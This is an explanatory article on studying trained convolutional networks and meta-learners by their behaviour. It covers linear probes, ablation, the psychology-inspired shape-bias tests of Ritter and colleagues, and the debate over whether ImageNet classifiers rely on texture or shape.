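# Explaining convolutional networks and meta-learners by analysing the behaviour of trained models

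## What does it mean to explain a trained network by its behaviour?

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, layer after layer. It is most often used to name the main object in a photograph. Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks so that it can solve a new task from few examples, such as telling five unfamiliar written characters apart after seeing each one once. Neither kind of system outputs reasons for its answers. Anyone with a copy can inspect the parameters, but there are too many to read. AlexNet, an early and much-studied convolutional network, has about 61 million, and Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, judges that nobody could understand such a model by examining them. Researchers therefore experiment on the trained network. They choose inputs, record outputs, alter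 the image or the network, and infer from the results what the network responds to.

### Filters, layers and class scores

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network places the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products. For example, a patch of four pixels might have a bright top row (1 and 1) and a dark bottom row (0 and 0), and the filter might have 1 and 1 in its top row and −1 and −1 in its bottom row. The output is then (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (0 × −1) = 2. With the same filter, an evenly bright patch gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and a patch that is dark above and bright below gives −2. The filter therefore detects horizontal edges with the bright side on top.

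The network slides this filter across the image, and the outputs, arranged by position, form a feature map. If the image is four pixels by four, with two bright rows above two dark ones, the map is three by three, with a row of 2s between two rows of 0s. The 2s mark the edge. Because the filter uses the same four weights at every position, it detects the edge wherever it is. Most networks then set negative outputs to zero and shrink the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

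A layer holds many filters and produces one map for each. The filters of the next layer run over the whole stack of maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. In AlexNet, 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels turn a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of 55 by 55. After five such layers, 256 maps of 6 by 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. Two further layers, in which a separate weight connects every input to every output, reduce these to 4,096 numbers, and a last layer turns those into 1,000 class scores. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The last layer is called the head, and all the layers before it, which compute features, are called the body.

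Training starts from random weights, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error on labelled images. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, engineers who know the architecture and the procedure still do not know which patterns the filters have come to detect.

### Learning from a support set

A meta-learner gets a new list of categories with each task, while an ordinary classifier's list is fixed. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested a meta-learner on N-way k-shot tasks, which have N classes and k labelled examples of each. For a 5-way 1-shot task, they picked five handwritten characters from Omniglot that had not appeared in training. Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. The model received one labelled drawing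 of each of the five characters (the support set) and then had to classify an unlabelled drawing of one of them (the query). It was correct 98.1% of the time, against 41.7% for comparing raw pixels and 20% for guessing.

Training consists of thousands of such tasks, called episodes, each with its own classes, support set and queries. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes meta-learning as treating entire tasks as training examples. Training reduces the model's error on the queries, which it answers after it has had access to the support set. Researchers hold back whole tasks for the final test, whereas for an ordinary classifier they would hold back single images.

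Most meta-learners belong to one of three families, which differ in where the information from the support set goes.

Some methods learn an initialisation. MAML, by Finn and colleagues, searches for starting weights that one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support set can turn into a good classifier for the new task.

Other methods learn a measure of similarity. The network's body computes features for every image, and the model, without changing its weights, gives the query the label of whatever it most resembles. Matching networks compare the query with each support example. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) introduced prototypical networks, which compare the query with the average of each class's examples. The two methods therefore coincide when each class has only one example.

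The third family is networks with memory, which read the support set as a sequence and store what they need in an internal state. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes a version in which each character arrives with the correct label of the previous character. The labels are random in every episode, so the network cannot have learned them during training and has to link each drawing to its label within the episode. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) points out that reading in sequence makes the answer depend on the order of the support set, which has no natural order.

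### Generalisation and inductive bias

A network generalises when it gives right answers on inputs it was not trained on. These inputs may be held-out data from the same source as the training data, usually obtained by randomly dividing one collection. They may also be out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source or from different conditions, such as sketches for a network trained only on photographs. A network can be accurate on held-out data from the same source and still fail on out-of-distribution data, because it may rely on a shortcut, a rule that works only while some incidental correlation holds.

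The same distinction applies to the tasks given to meta-learners. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and built 5-way 1-shot tasks from them. A baseline that compared images by the features of an ordinary convolutional classifier scored 87.6% when the 118 categories were chosen at random. The same baseline scored 59.8% when they removed all the dogs instead, trained on everything else and tested on dogs. The network had never seen a dog, but the tasks may also have been harder, because five breeds of dog presumably look more alike than five random categories. Raw pixel comparison scored about 42% on random classes and 41% on dogs, so the dog tasks were not much harder for a method without any training, though pixel comparison is a crude measure of difficulty. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*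 (2025) still describes methods of all three families as adapting well only to new tasks that resemble the training tasks.

Training data rarely determine how a network should treat inputs unlike them. Photographs of cats, for example, show both a cat's outline and its fur, so a classifier could learn to recognise cats by either. A learner's tendency to generalise by one property of the data when several would fit is called its inductive bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) exposed this bias using images that combined, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. It also showed that suitable training data could change the preference, so a trained network's bias comes partly from its training data.

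Design contributes too. Snell and colleagues chose prototypical networks for their simple bias, the assumption that the examples of a class cluster around a single point in feature space. This assumption is sensible when there are five examples, but it would work badly for a class that forms two separate clusters, because the average of its examples could lie between them, near neither.

### Three kinds of evidence

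The experiments in this field differ in how far the researcher intervenes.

The least invasive method is to observe a network's outputs on chosen inputs. Ordinary test images seldom distinguish one explanation from another, so researchers build a probe dataset, a small set of inputs on which competing hypotheses predict different outputs. If a network labels an image of a cat with elephant-skin texture "elephant", the hypothesis that it classifies by outline alone is wrong, at least for that image. Observing outputs can rule out hypotheses and measure how often a pattern holds, but it cannot show which part of the image or the network produced the answer.

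Changing the input gets closer to identifying what causes an output. Fong took a photograph that a classifier labelled "flute" with a probability of 0.9973, and used an algorithm to find a small region to blur. Blurring that region reduced the probability to 0.0007. The two images are otherwise the same, so the edit must have caused the difference in output. The loss of the flute may not be the reason, though, because an edit also adds something to the image. Fong's method favours small masks, because blurring the whole picture would destroy the prediction without showing which part mattered. It also favours smooth masks, because a jagged one can in effect draw a new object into the image and change the output that way.

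Researchers can also change the network's internals. Ablation disables a part, such as one unit (e.g. a single filter's output), and measures how the network's output changes. Activation patching runs the network on two images, copies the internal values at one place from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. If the answer moves towards that of the source image, the copied values influence the answer. These interventions give the strongest evidence of the three about what information the network computes with, but they can leave it unclear where the network uses that information. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives an example from language models, where removing information about parts of speech from an early layer would harm the output even if the network processed parts of speech several layers later.

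Researchers commonly confuse these grades of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they often make causal claims when their evidence shows only an association.

### Linear probes

One popular technique examines a network's activations, the numbers its layers output, without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained convolutional network and trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict an image's category from a layer's activations. The probe can only weight these numbers and add them up. Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer because it doesn't affect the network it measures. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, the probe's error was 0.99 on the input pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after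 the last.

That decline means that the category becomes easier for a simple classifier to extract, not that information about it increases. Each layer computes only from what the previous one passes on, so it cannot add information about the category. Ivanova and colleagues borrow a warning from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. Restricting the probe to a linear rule only partly guards against this mistake. In Alain and Bengio's own results on handwritten digits, probe error already fell from 8% to 2% in a network with random weights, before any training.

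A successful probe shows that information is available in a layer, but not that the network's answer depends on it. For example, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applied probes to AlexNet, whose answers tend to follow texture when texture and shape conflict. Probes on the convolutional layers still identified shape more accurately (77.9%) than texture (65.6%), though shape became harder to read in the layers closer to the output.

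Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both properties in the same model. They trained a vision transformer to count black rectangles. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between them. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet copying in that patch's activations from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying activations from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is one model on very artificial pictures, so it is weak evidence of how common the mismatch is, but it does show that a probe can mislead in both directions. A natural remedy is to delete the information that a probe has found and see whether the outputs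 change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises earlier work that did this and found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the task.

### Different mechanisms, same outputs

The main limit of behavioural evidence is that two different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every input tested. A better choice of input can often distinguish them. For example, a classifier that relies on fur and one that relies on outline agree on ordinary cats but disagree on a cat with elephant skin. However, a probe dataset separates only the hypotheses its designers considered.

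Sometimes no choice of input can reveal which mechanism a network uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a feed-forward chain, whose units do not. When the output is read, it depends on the input in exactly the same way in both networks, so trials that only set the input and read the output cannot distinguish them, however many are run. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right answer after about 17 trials.

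This also happens outside purpose-built examples. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then swapped the activations of groups of units between inputs, looking for the smallest group whose swap transferred the answer more than 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The exact sizes depend on the 90% threshold, but the networks clearly differed internally despite their identical accuracy.

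Access to a network's internals does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible sub-networks. Many of these reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and they could interpret a single sub-network as logic gates in several ways. They also proposed two different algorithms and tested each by intervening on the units, and both scored perfectly.

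How much a difference in mechanism matters depends on the question. Two networks that agree on every possible input also generalise identically, though their internal differences still matter to someone auditing the mechanism for its own sake. For generalisation, the difficult cases are networks that agree on the test set but differ on other inputs. Behavioural experiments have an advantage here because they can measure those differences directly. *Position* (2026), a defence of behavioural tests, also argues that findings about internal parts are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across settings. It proposes using behaviour to find a pattern worth explaining and internal experiments to find out how the network produces it.

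## What can experiments from psychology show about a trained network?

Psychologists also cannot observe a mind's workings directly, so they infer them by choosing what people see and recording what they do. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an experiment on how children learn words to two image models, a convolutional classifier and a meta-learner built on top of it. It tested whether the models extend a new name to things of the same shape or the same colour.

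### The problem of what a new word refers to

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed the problem in 1960 with the example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an entirely unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing, this particular rabbit or "undetached parts of rabbits", and Quine argued that the possibilities are endless. He used the example to attack the idea that meanings are events in the mind. Developmental psychologists took it up in the 1970s to study how children learn words. Children often need only one or two examples, so something must rule out most of the possible meanings.

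Psychologists proposed that children use a set of biases to learn new words. Children assume that a new word names a whole object and not one of its parts. They also tend to assume that a thing has only one name, so a new word probably belongs to something they cannot name yet (the mutual exclusivity bias). And they extend a new name to things of the same shape (the shape bias).

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested the shape bias in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes how they showed a three-year-old a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches across and called it a "dax". They then brought out seven other toys, some with the same shape but a different size or material, others with the same size and texture but a different shape, and asked whether each was a dax. Children mostly judged by shape.

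Children can acquire this bias through learning. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, taught eight 17-month-olds four made-up names over seven weekly play sessions. Each name applied to two objects that matched only in shape. When the children later heard new names for new objects, they extended each name to the object with the same shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for eight untrained children and 33% expected from guessing among the three objects on offer. In a second experiment, children who played with the same training objects without hearing names for them did so 32% of the time, so sorting objects by shape was not enough without learning their names.

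*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirms that the bias exists. Its general strength is less certain, because the results varied enormously from study to study and there were signs that journals had favoured positive findings.

### From a hypothesis to a probe dataset

Ritter and colleagues present their method as a general procedure:

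1. Propose a property of the input that the model may be using. No program needs to be able to compute it, but a person should be able to judge it by looking. The shape of an object qualifies.
2. Work out how the model would answer on particular inputs if it did use that property.
3. Build a probe dataset that covers the relevant range of the property.
4. Run the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

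They recommend the procedure especially where training data are scarce and somebody needs to know how the model will behave anyway.

The test for shape bias uses triples of images, each made up of a probe, a shape match (same shape as the probe, different colour) and a colour match (same colour, different shape). One sentence in the paper swaps these two descriptions, but the example images and the rest of the text agree with the descriptions given here. The model receives the shape match and the colour match as its support set, each with its own label, and must give one of the two labels to the probe. Neither answer is wrong, so the choice shows which property the model gives more weight.

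The first dataset has 150 photographs of objects that Linda Smith's laboratory at Indiana University had used with children. The objects form ten triples, each photographed on five backgrounds, which gives 50 triples of images. One of the researchers assembled the second dataset in about two days with Google Image Search. It has 30 triples of real objects on white backgrounds, chosen because the objects were unlikely to appear in ImageNet. In one triple, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the colour match is a silver guitar capo and the shape match is a black tuning fork.

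### How the two models choose a label

The simpler model uses Inception, one of the best ImageNet classifiers of its time, to turn each image x into a list of features h(x). It then computes the distances d(h(probe), h(shape match)) and d(h(probe), h(colour match)) and gives the probe the label of its nearest neighbour. Vinyals and colleagues had used the same model as their ImageNet baseline.

The other model is a matching network, which nearly halved that baseline's errors on random ImageNet classes and reached 93.2% accuracy. It gives every support image xᵢ a weight, called attention, that depends on its similarity to the query x̂:

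a(x̂, xᵢ) = exp(c(f(x̂), g(xᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(c(f(x̂), g(xⱼ)))

Here f and g are the networks that compute features for the query and for the support images, and c is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The denominator sums over the whole support set, so the weights add up to 1. The model adds up the weights for each label and chooses the label with the largest total. Suppose the probe's similarity is 0.8 to the shape match and 0.3 to the colour match. The exponentials are 2.23 and 1.35, so the weights are 2.23 / 3.58 = 0.62 and 1.35 / 3.58 = 0.38, and the model chooses the shape match's label.

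With one example per label, the most similar support image always gets the largest weight. On these triples, the matching network therefore chooses a nearest neighbour, as the baseline does, and can differ from it only in how it measures similarity. Its functions f and g start from Inception's features and adjust them with recurrent networks that take the whole support set as input, so the features of one image can depend on which others are present. Ritter and colleagues kept Inception frozen and trained these recurrent networks on one-shot ImageNet tasks, reshuffling the labels between updates so that the network could not memorise them.

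### Scores for shape against colour

The bias score is the share of probes to which the model assigns the shape match's label. A score of 1 means the model always follows shape, 0 means it always follows colour, and 0.5 means it has no overall preference.

| Model | Laboratory objects (50 triples) | Objects from the web (30 triples) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception with nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.97 |
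| Matching network | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Inception's score of 0.68 means it chose the shape match in 34 of 50 triples. If the triples were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.81, which excludes 0.5. But the triples are ten sets of objects, each shown on five backgrounds. If the background never affected the choice, there would effectively be only ten observations, and the interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.97. Since 34 is not a multiple of five, the background must have affected the choice for at least one set, so the right width is somewhere between these two.

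The 0.97 on the second dataset, or 29 of 30, is stronger statistically because the 30 sets of objects are all different. But the shape match can also be the same kind of object as the probe, as in the tuning fork triple, so a model that grouped images by kind would choose it whether or not it used shape. The laboratory objects suit the question better because children's word-learning experiments use unfamiliar things that belong to no known kind.

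Training produced most of the preference for shape. Ritter and colleagues also measured the scores of 15 Inception networks during training. On the laboratory objects, the average score rose from 0.448, a slight preference for colour, to 0.628. On the web objects, it rose from 0.593 to 0.958. Both increases came early, long before the networks had finished learning to classify.

### Equal accuracy, different preferences

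These 15 networks had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. All of them reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet their final shape scores on the laboratory objects had a standard deviation of 0.049, or two to three triples out of 50. On the web objects, the standard deviation was 0.037. Individual networks' shape scores also changed during training, by up to three standard deviations.

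Accuracy was not significantly correlated with the bias on either the laboratory objects (0.15) or the web objects (−0.06). With 15 networks, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.6. The narrow range of accuracies also makes a relationship harder to detect. Whether or not the two are related, networks with nearly equal scores on the standard test gave different answers to the same ambiguous images, so a user cannot predict from the score which answers a network will give.

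Ritter and colleagues' claim that the networks reached "qualitatively different solutions" seems too strong. The average network clearly prefers shape, and a spread of 0.049 is no larger than one would expect if all 15 had the same general preference and disagreed only about a few borderline objects. Checking whether the networks that score high on one dataset also score high on the other would help to distinguish these possibilities.

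The variation still matters to anyone who deploys such a model. The paper's example is a system that learns to recognise fruit from single pictures. Colour often distinguishes one fruit from another, so a feature extractor that favours shape is a poor starting point. A developer who finds an unwanted bias can change the architecture or the training data. If neither is feasible, they can train several seeds, or save one network at several points in training, and keep the version whose bias suits the task.

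### A bias passed from one module to another

Ritter and colleagues then compared 45 matching networks with the Inception networks that supplied their features. Each matching network had nearly the same shape score as its Inception network throughout its training, whereas the Inception scores had fluctuated during their own training. A paired test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.167). This doesn't prove that the scores are equal, but together with the close match within individual pairs, it is good evidence that the meta-learner inherits its bias.

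The matching network's design makes it fairly likely to inherit Inception's bias. In the version by Vinyals and colleagues, the recurrent parts add their output to the original features instead of replacing them, so images with similar Inception features will tend to stay similar. Freezing Inception also matters, because Vinyals and colleagues had continued to train it with the rest of the network, and the 2017 experiment cannot show whether the bias would have survived that training.

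A frozen extractor does not always determine the outcome. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) also kept their image encoders frozen, and trained a linear projection of the features together with a sequence model that had to work out thousands of tasks from examples. They then tested the projected features alone against 4.6 million human judgements about which of three images is the odd one out. For all four encoders, the projected features predicted people's choices better than the original features did. Exposure to the tasks alone does not explain this, because a control model that learned the same tasks without having to infer them from examples did worse in most comparisons. The choice of tasks also mattered, as tasks about high-level concepts, such as small animals, brought the features closer to human judgements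 than tasks about textures and object parts. The matching networks of 2017 were trained on ImageNet categories, which Inception had already been trained on, so perhaps this training did little to change how they measured similarity.

### Mechanisms, causes and children

Ritter and colleagues state that their results do not reveal the mechanism, and they suggest ablation as a next step. A shape score does not show which units detect shape or how they outweigh the units that detect colour. It also compares shape only with colour, not with texture. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) found that whether networks prefer shape to texture depends on how the test is run.

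Other experiments controlled what a network learns to find out where such a bias comes from. For *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), researchers trained 20 small convolutional networks to name objects by shape while colour and texture varied at random. The networks' shape bias grew with their vocabulary, as it does in toddlers. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) reports a colour bias in an agent that learned words in a simulated world. The agent strongly preferred colour after learning only colour words, as expected, but it also preferred colour after learning eight shape and eight colour words. So a network does not favour shape by default, and the bias of the Inception networks probably comes largely from the categories in ImageNet.

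This bears on a bolder proposal in the 2017 paper, that matching networks could model how people learn a word from one example. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) liken matching networks to exemplar models, a long-standing psychological theory that people classify a new thing by its similarity to remembered examples. Ritter and colleagues also point out that the bias strengthens during training, much as it is stronger in older children. However, it strengthened in Inception, an ordinary classifier, while the matching network's bias stayed constant as it learned to learn. The meta-analysis of 71 studies also weakens the comparison with children, because it found no reliable change in the bias with age.

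Recent work has started to look for the mechanism that behavioural tests do not identify. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, start with the gavagai problem and ask how a network without explicit rules can have the biases that make fast learning possible. They used MAML to train the starting weights of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on a family of sequences that each alternate between two numbers, such as 5 42 5 42. After one update, the meta-learned networks scored a perfect 1.00 on reproducing a new sequence type, while randomly initialised networks scored 0.062 after five.

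Adding the weights of a network adapted to the pair (1, 5) to those of one adapted to (2, 6), then subtracting those of one adapted to (2, 5), produced a working network for (1, 6), which nobody had trained. This worked much more reliably with meta-learned starting weights than with random or ordinarily pre-trained ones. The difference suggests that the bias lies partly in how the starting weights direct later learning, which tests of outputs alone could not have shown. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for a preference such as shape over colour.

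### Later psychological tests of models that learn from examples

Binz and colleagues recommend treating a meta-learned model like a participant in a psychology experiment, because meta-learning produces no formula for researchers to inspect. When researchers instead write down a statistical model of learning, they can sometimes solve its equations and inspect the answer.

The closest successor to the 2017 experiment tested vision-language models, which accept images and text and can learn a new category from examples in their prompt without changing their weights. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. They photographed new toys so that the images could not have been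 in the training data. Their score is the share of shape choices minus the share of colour choices, so Inception's 0.68 would be 0.36 on their scale.

The models showed a moderate preference for shape on average. In the naming tasks, this preference was stronger when they saw the objects than when they read descriptions of them. Models also leaned towards whichever property came first in a description. A bias of this kind is therefore hard to treat as a fixed trait of a model, because the same model can generalise differently when the same objects are presented in another format. A score of zero can mean either that a model has no preference or that it refused to extend the new name to anything, as Claude and GPT-4o did in one task with written descriptions.

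Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, used ratings instead of forced choices. They showed five vision-language models an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 of the same pairs. For both people and models, adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings far more than changing the colour. The models also tended not to use a new name for a familiar object, such as "blomwich" for a chair. This resembles children's mutual exclusivity bias.

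But the models' ratings were much too high. Halfway through the series of alterations, people's average ratings for deformed objects and objects with missing parts had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. To test whether one model, Qwen2-VL, was just inclined to agree, Tür and colleagues showed it pairs of completely unrelated objects, and it still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. The 2017 triples could not have revealed this problem, because the model had to choose one of two labels and could not reject both.

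## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by texture or by shape?

Ritter and colleagues compared shape with colour. A longer dispute concerns shape and texture, the repeating surface pattern of, say, fur or elephant skin. Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, so that the later layers recognise shapes. Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues challenged this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with a test that became standard. Since 2025, several groups have disputed both the test and its conclusion.

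### Cats with elephant skin

One way to test whether networks rely on texture is to remove it. Geirhos and colleagues did this with silhouettes and line drawings, and networks did much worse than people. But the networks were trained on photographs, so they may have done badly because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers needed fairly natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

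They made these cue-conflict images with style transfer, which uses a trained network to give one photograph the surface of another. A program runs a photograph of a cat through the network and records the feature maps of a deep layer. These maps depend on where things are, so they stand for the cat's shape. The program then runs a photograph of elephant skin through the network and computes, for each pair of filters i and j in a layer,

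Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

where Fᵢ(p) is the output of filter i at position p. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which features occur together but not where they occur, and so it stands for texture. Finally, the program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble the cat's and its G resembles that of the elephant skin.

The sources were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the study had classified every source photograph correctly. From these, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is the shape bias against texture:

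shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape and n_texture count the answers that match the image's shape and its texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith report that their ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%. The other images, about 40% of the total, don't count towards its shape bias of 19.5%.

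### Why ImageNet training favours texture

Geirhos and colleagues also gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the outlines of objects, but their texture no longer indicates the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to rely on shape rather than texture.

One reason convolutional networks normally don't rely on shape may be that ImageNet doesn't require it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets that classify an image using only small squares of it. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit receives input from a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A BagNet computes class scores for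 each square separately and averages them, so the arrangement of the squares cannot affect the answer. With 33-pixel squares, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained BagNets on the stylised images. With 9-pixel squares, top-five accuracy was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylised version. The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

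BagNets show that small patches are enough for ImageNet, but they don't show that ordinary networks use only small patches. Brendel and Bethge do have some direct evidence for VGG-16, whose accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled images into textures. But their scrambling method preserves the statistics of VGG's features, so it favours VGG, and it doesn't work for ResNets. Small patches can also contain small shapes, such as the beak that BagNets used to recognise flamingos, and not just texture.

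Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in the training procedure. They found that networks learned to sort ambiguous images by shape at least as easily as by texture. Ordinary ImageNet training, however, uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Crops this small often cut off an object's outline but keep its surface. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, keeping at least 64% of the photograph in each crop, and training for longer raised it to 62.2% without any paintings. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism of transformers, made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%).

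Training with text can have a similar effect. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on cue-conflict images, image encoders trained with language guidance relied much more on shape than standard encoders, which mostly followed texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network's choice when shape and texture conflict may not show what it uses on ordinary photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks may choose texture because the test images contain more of it. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole image. The texture also includes small shapes, since the "texture" of a bottle is a photograph of many bottles side by side. The test may also have biased people towards shape, because the icons they clicked on were silhouettes.

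Burgert and colleagues therefore remove one cue at a time from ordinary photographs:

- Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid and puts the pieces in random order. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape). A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel (local shape).
- Bilateral filtering reduces texture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Near pixels of similar colour get the most weight. Fur becomes an even surface, but edges stay fairly sharp because the pixels on the far side of an edge have a different colour and count for little.
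- Greyscale conversion removes colour.

The study reports relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and twenty people took part.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
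| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly, so its 28% corresponds to recognising about 26% of the images cut into 36 pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence. Better training did not reduce it in EfficientNet.

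On images 224 pixels wide, a 6 by 6 grid produces pieces about 37 pixels wide, so about 98% of 33-pixel squares would cross a cut. A 3 by 3 grid would leave about 44% of them whole. A BagNet, which ignores how image patches are arranged, would therefore probably also do badly on the 6 by 6 grid and much better on the 3 by 3 grid. The drop from 83% to 28% suggests that the network needs intact regions of roughly this size, but it does not show whether the network uses the shapes or the textures inside them.

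The comparison with texture has another weakness. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture. The two scales measure different things, but a network may well keep 80% of its accuracy "without texture" partly because about half of the texture remains.

They acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue without removing it, and that shuffling and smoothing both add artefacts. Some of the better-trained networks were also trained on similarly damaged images, such as ones with pieces cut out, which may explain part of their advantage.

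These problems affect their comparison across fields less, because it applies the same alterations to different kinds of image. They trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of natural photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Shuffling did the most harm on natural photographs. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, which matters for diagnosis from stained tissue or skin. Greyscale made no difference for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Satellite classifiers lost the most from smoothing, perhaps because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns. The features a network relies on therefore vary with the task, even when the architecture is the same.

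### Equal damage

A fair comparison of shape and texture needs alterations that destroy equal amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to provide one. They describe each image by a fixed set of handcrafted measurements, with no neural network involved, and calculate how well these separate the categories:

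J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J_altered / J_original. For example, if J falls from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. Networks are then compared by the accuracy they retain at similar levels of damage.

One experiment reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. By this measure, the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

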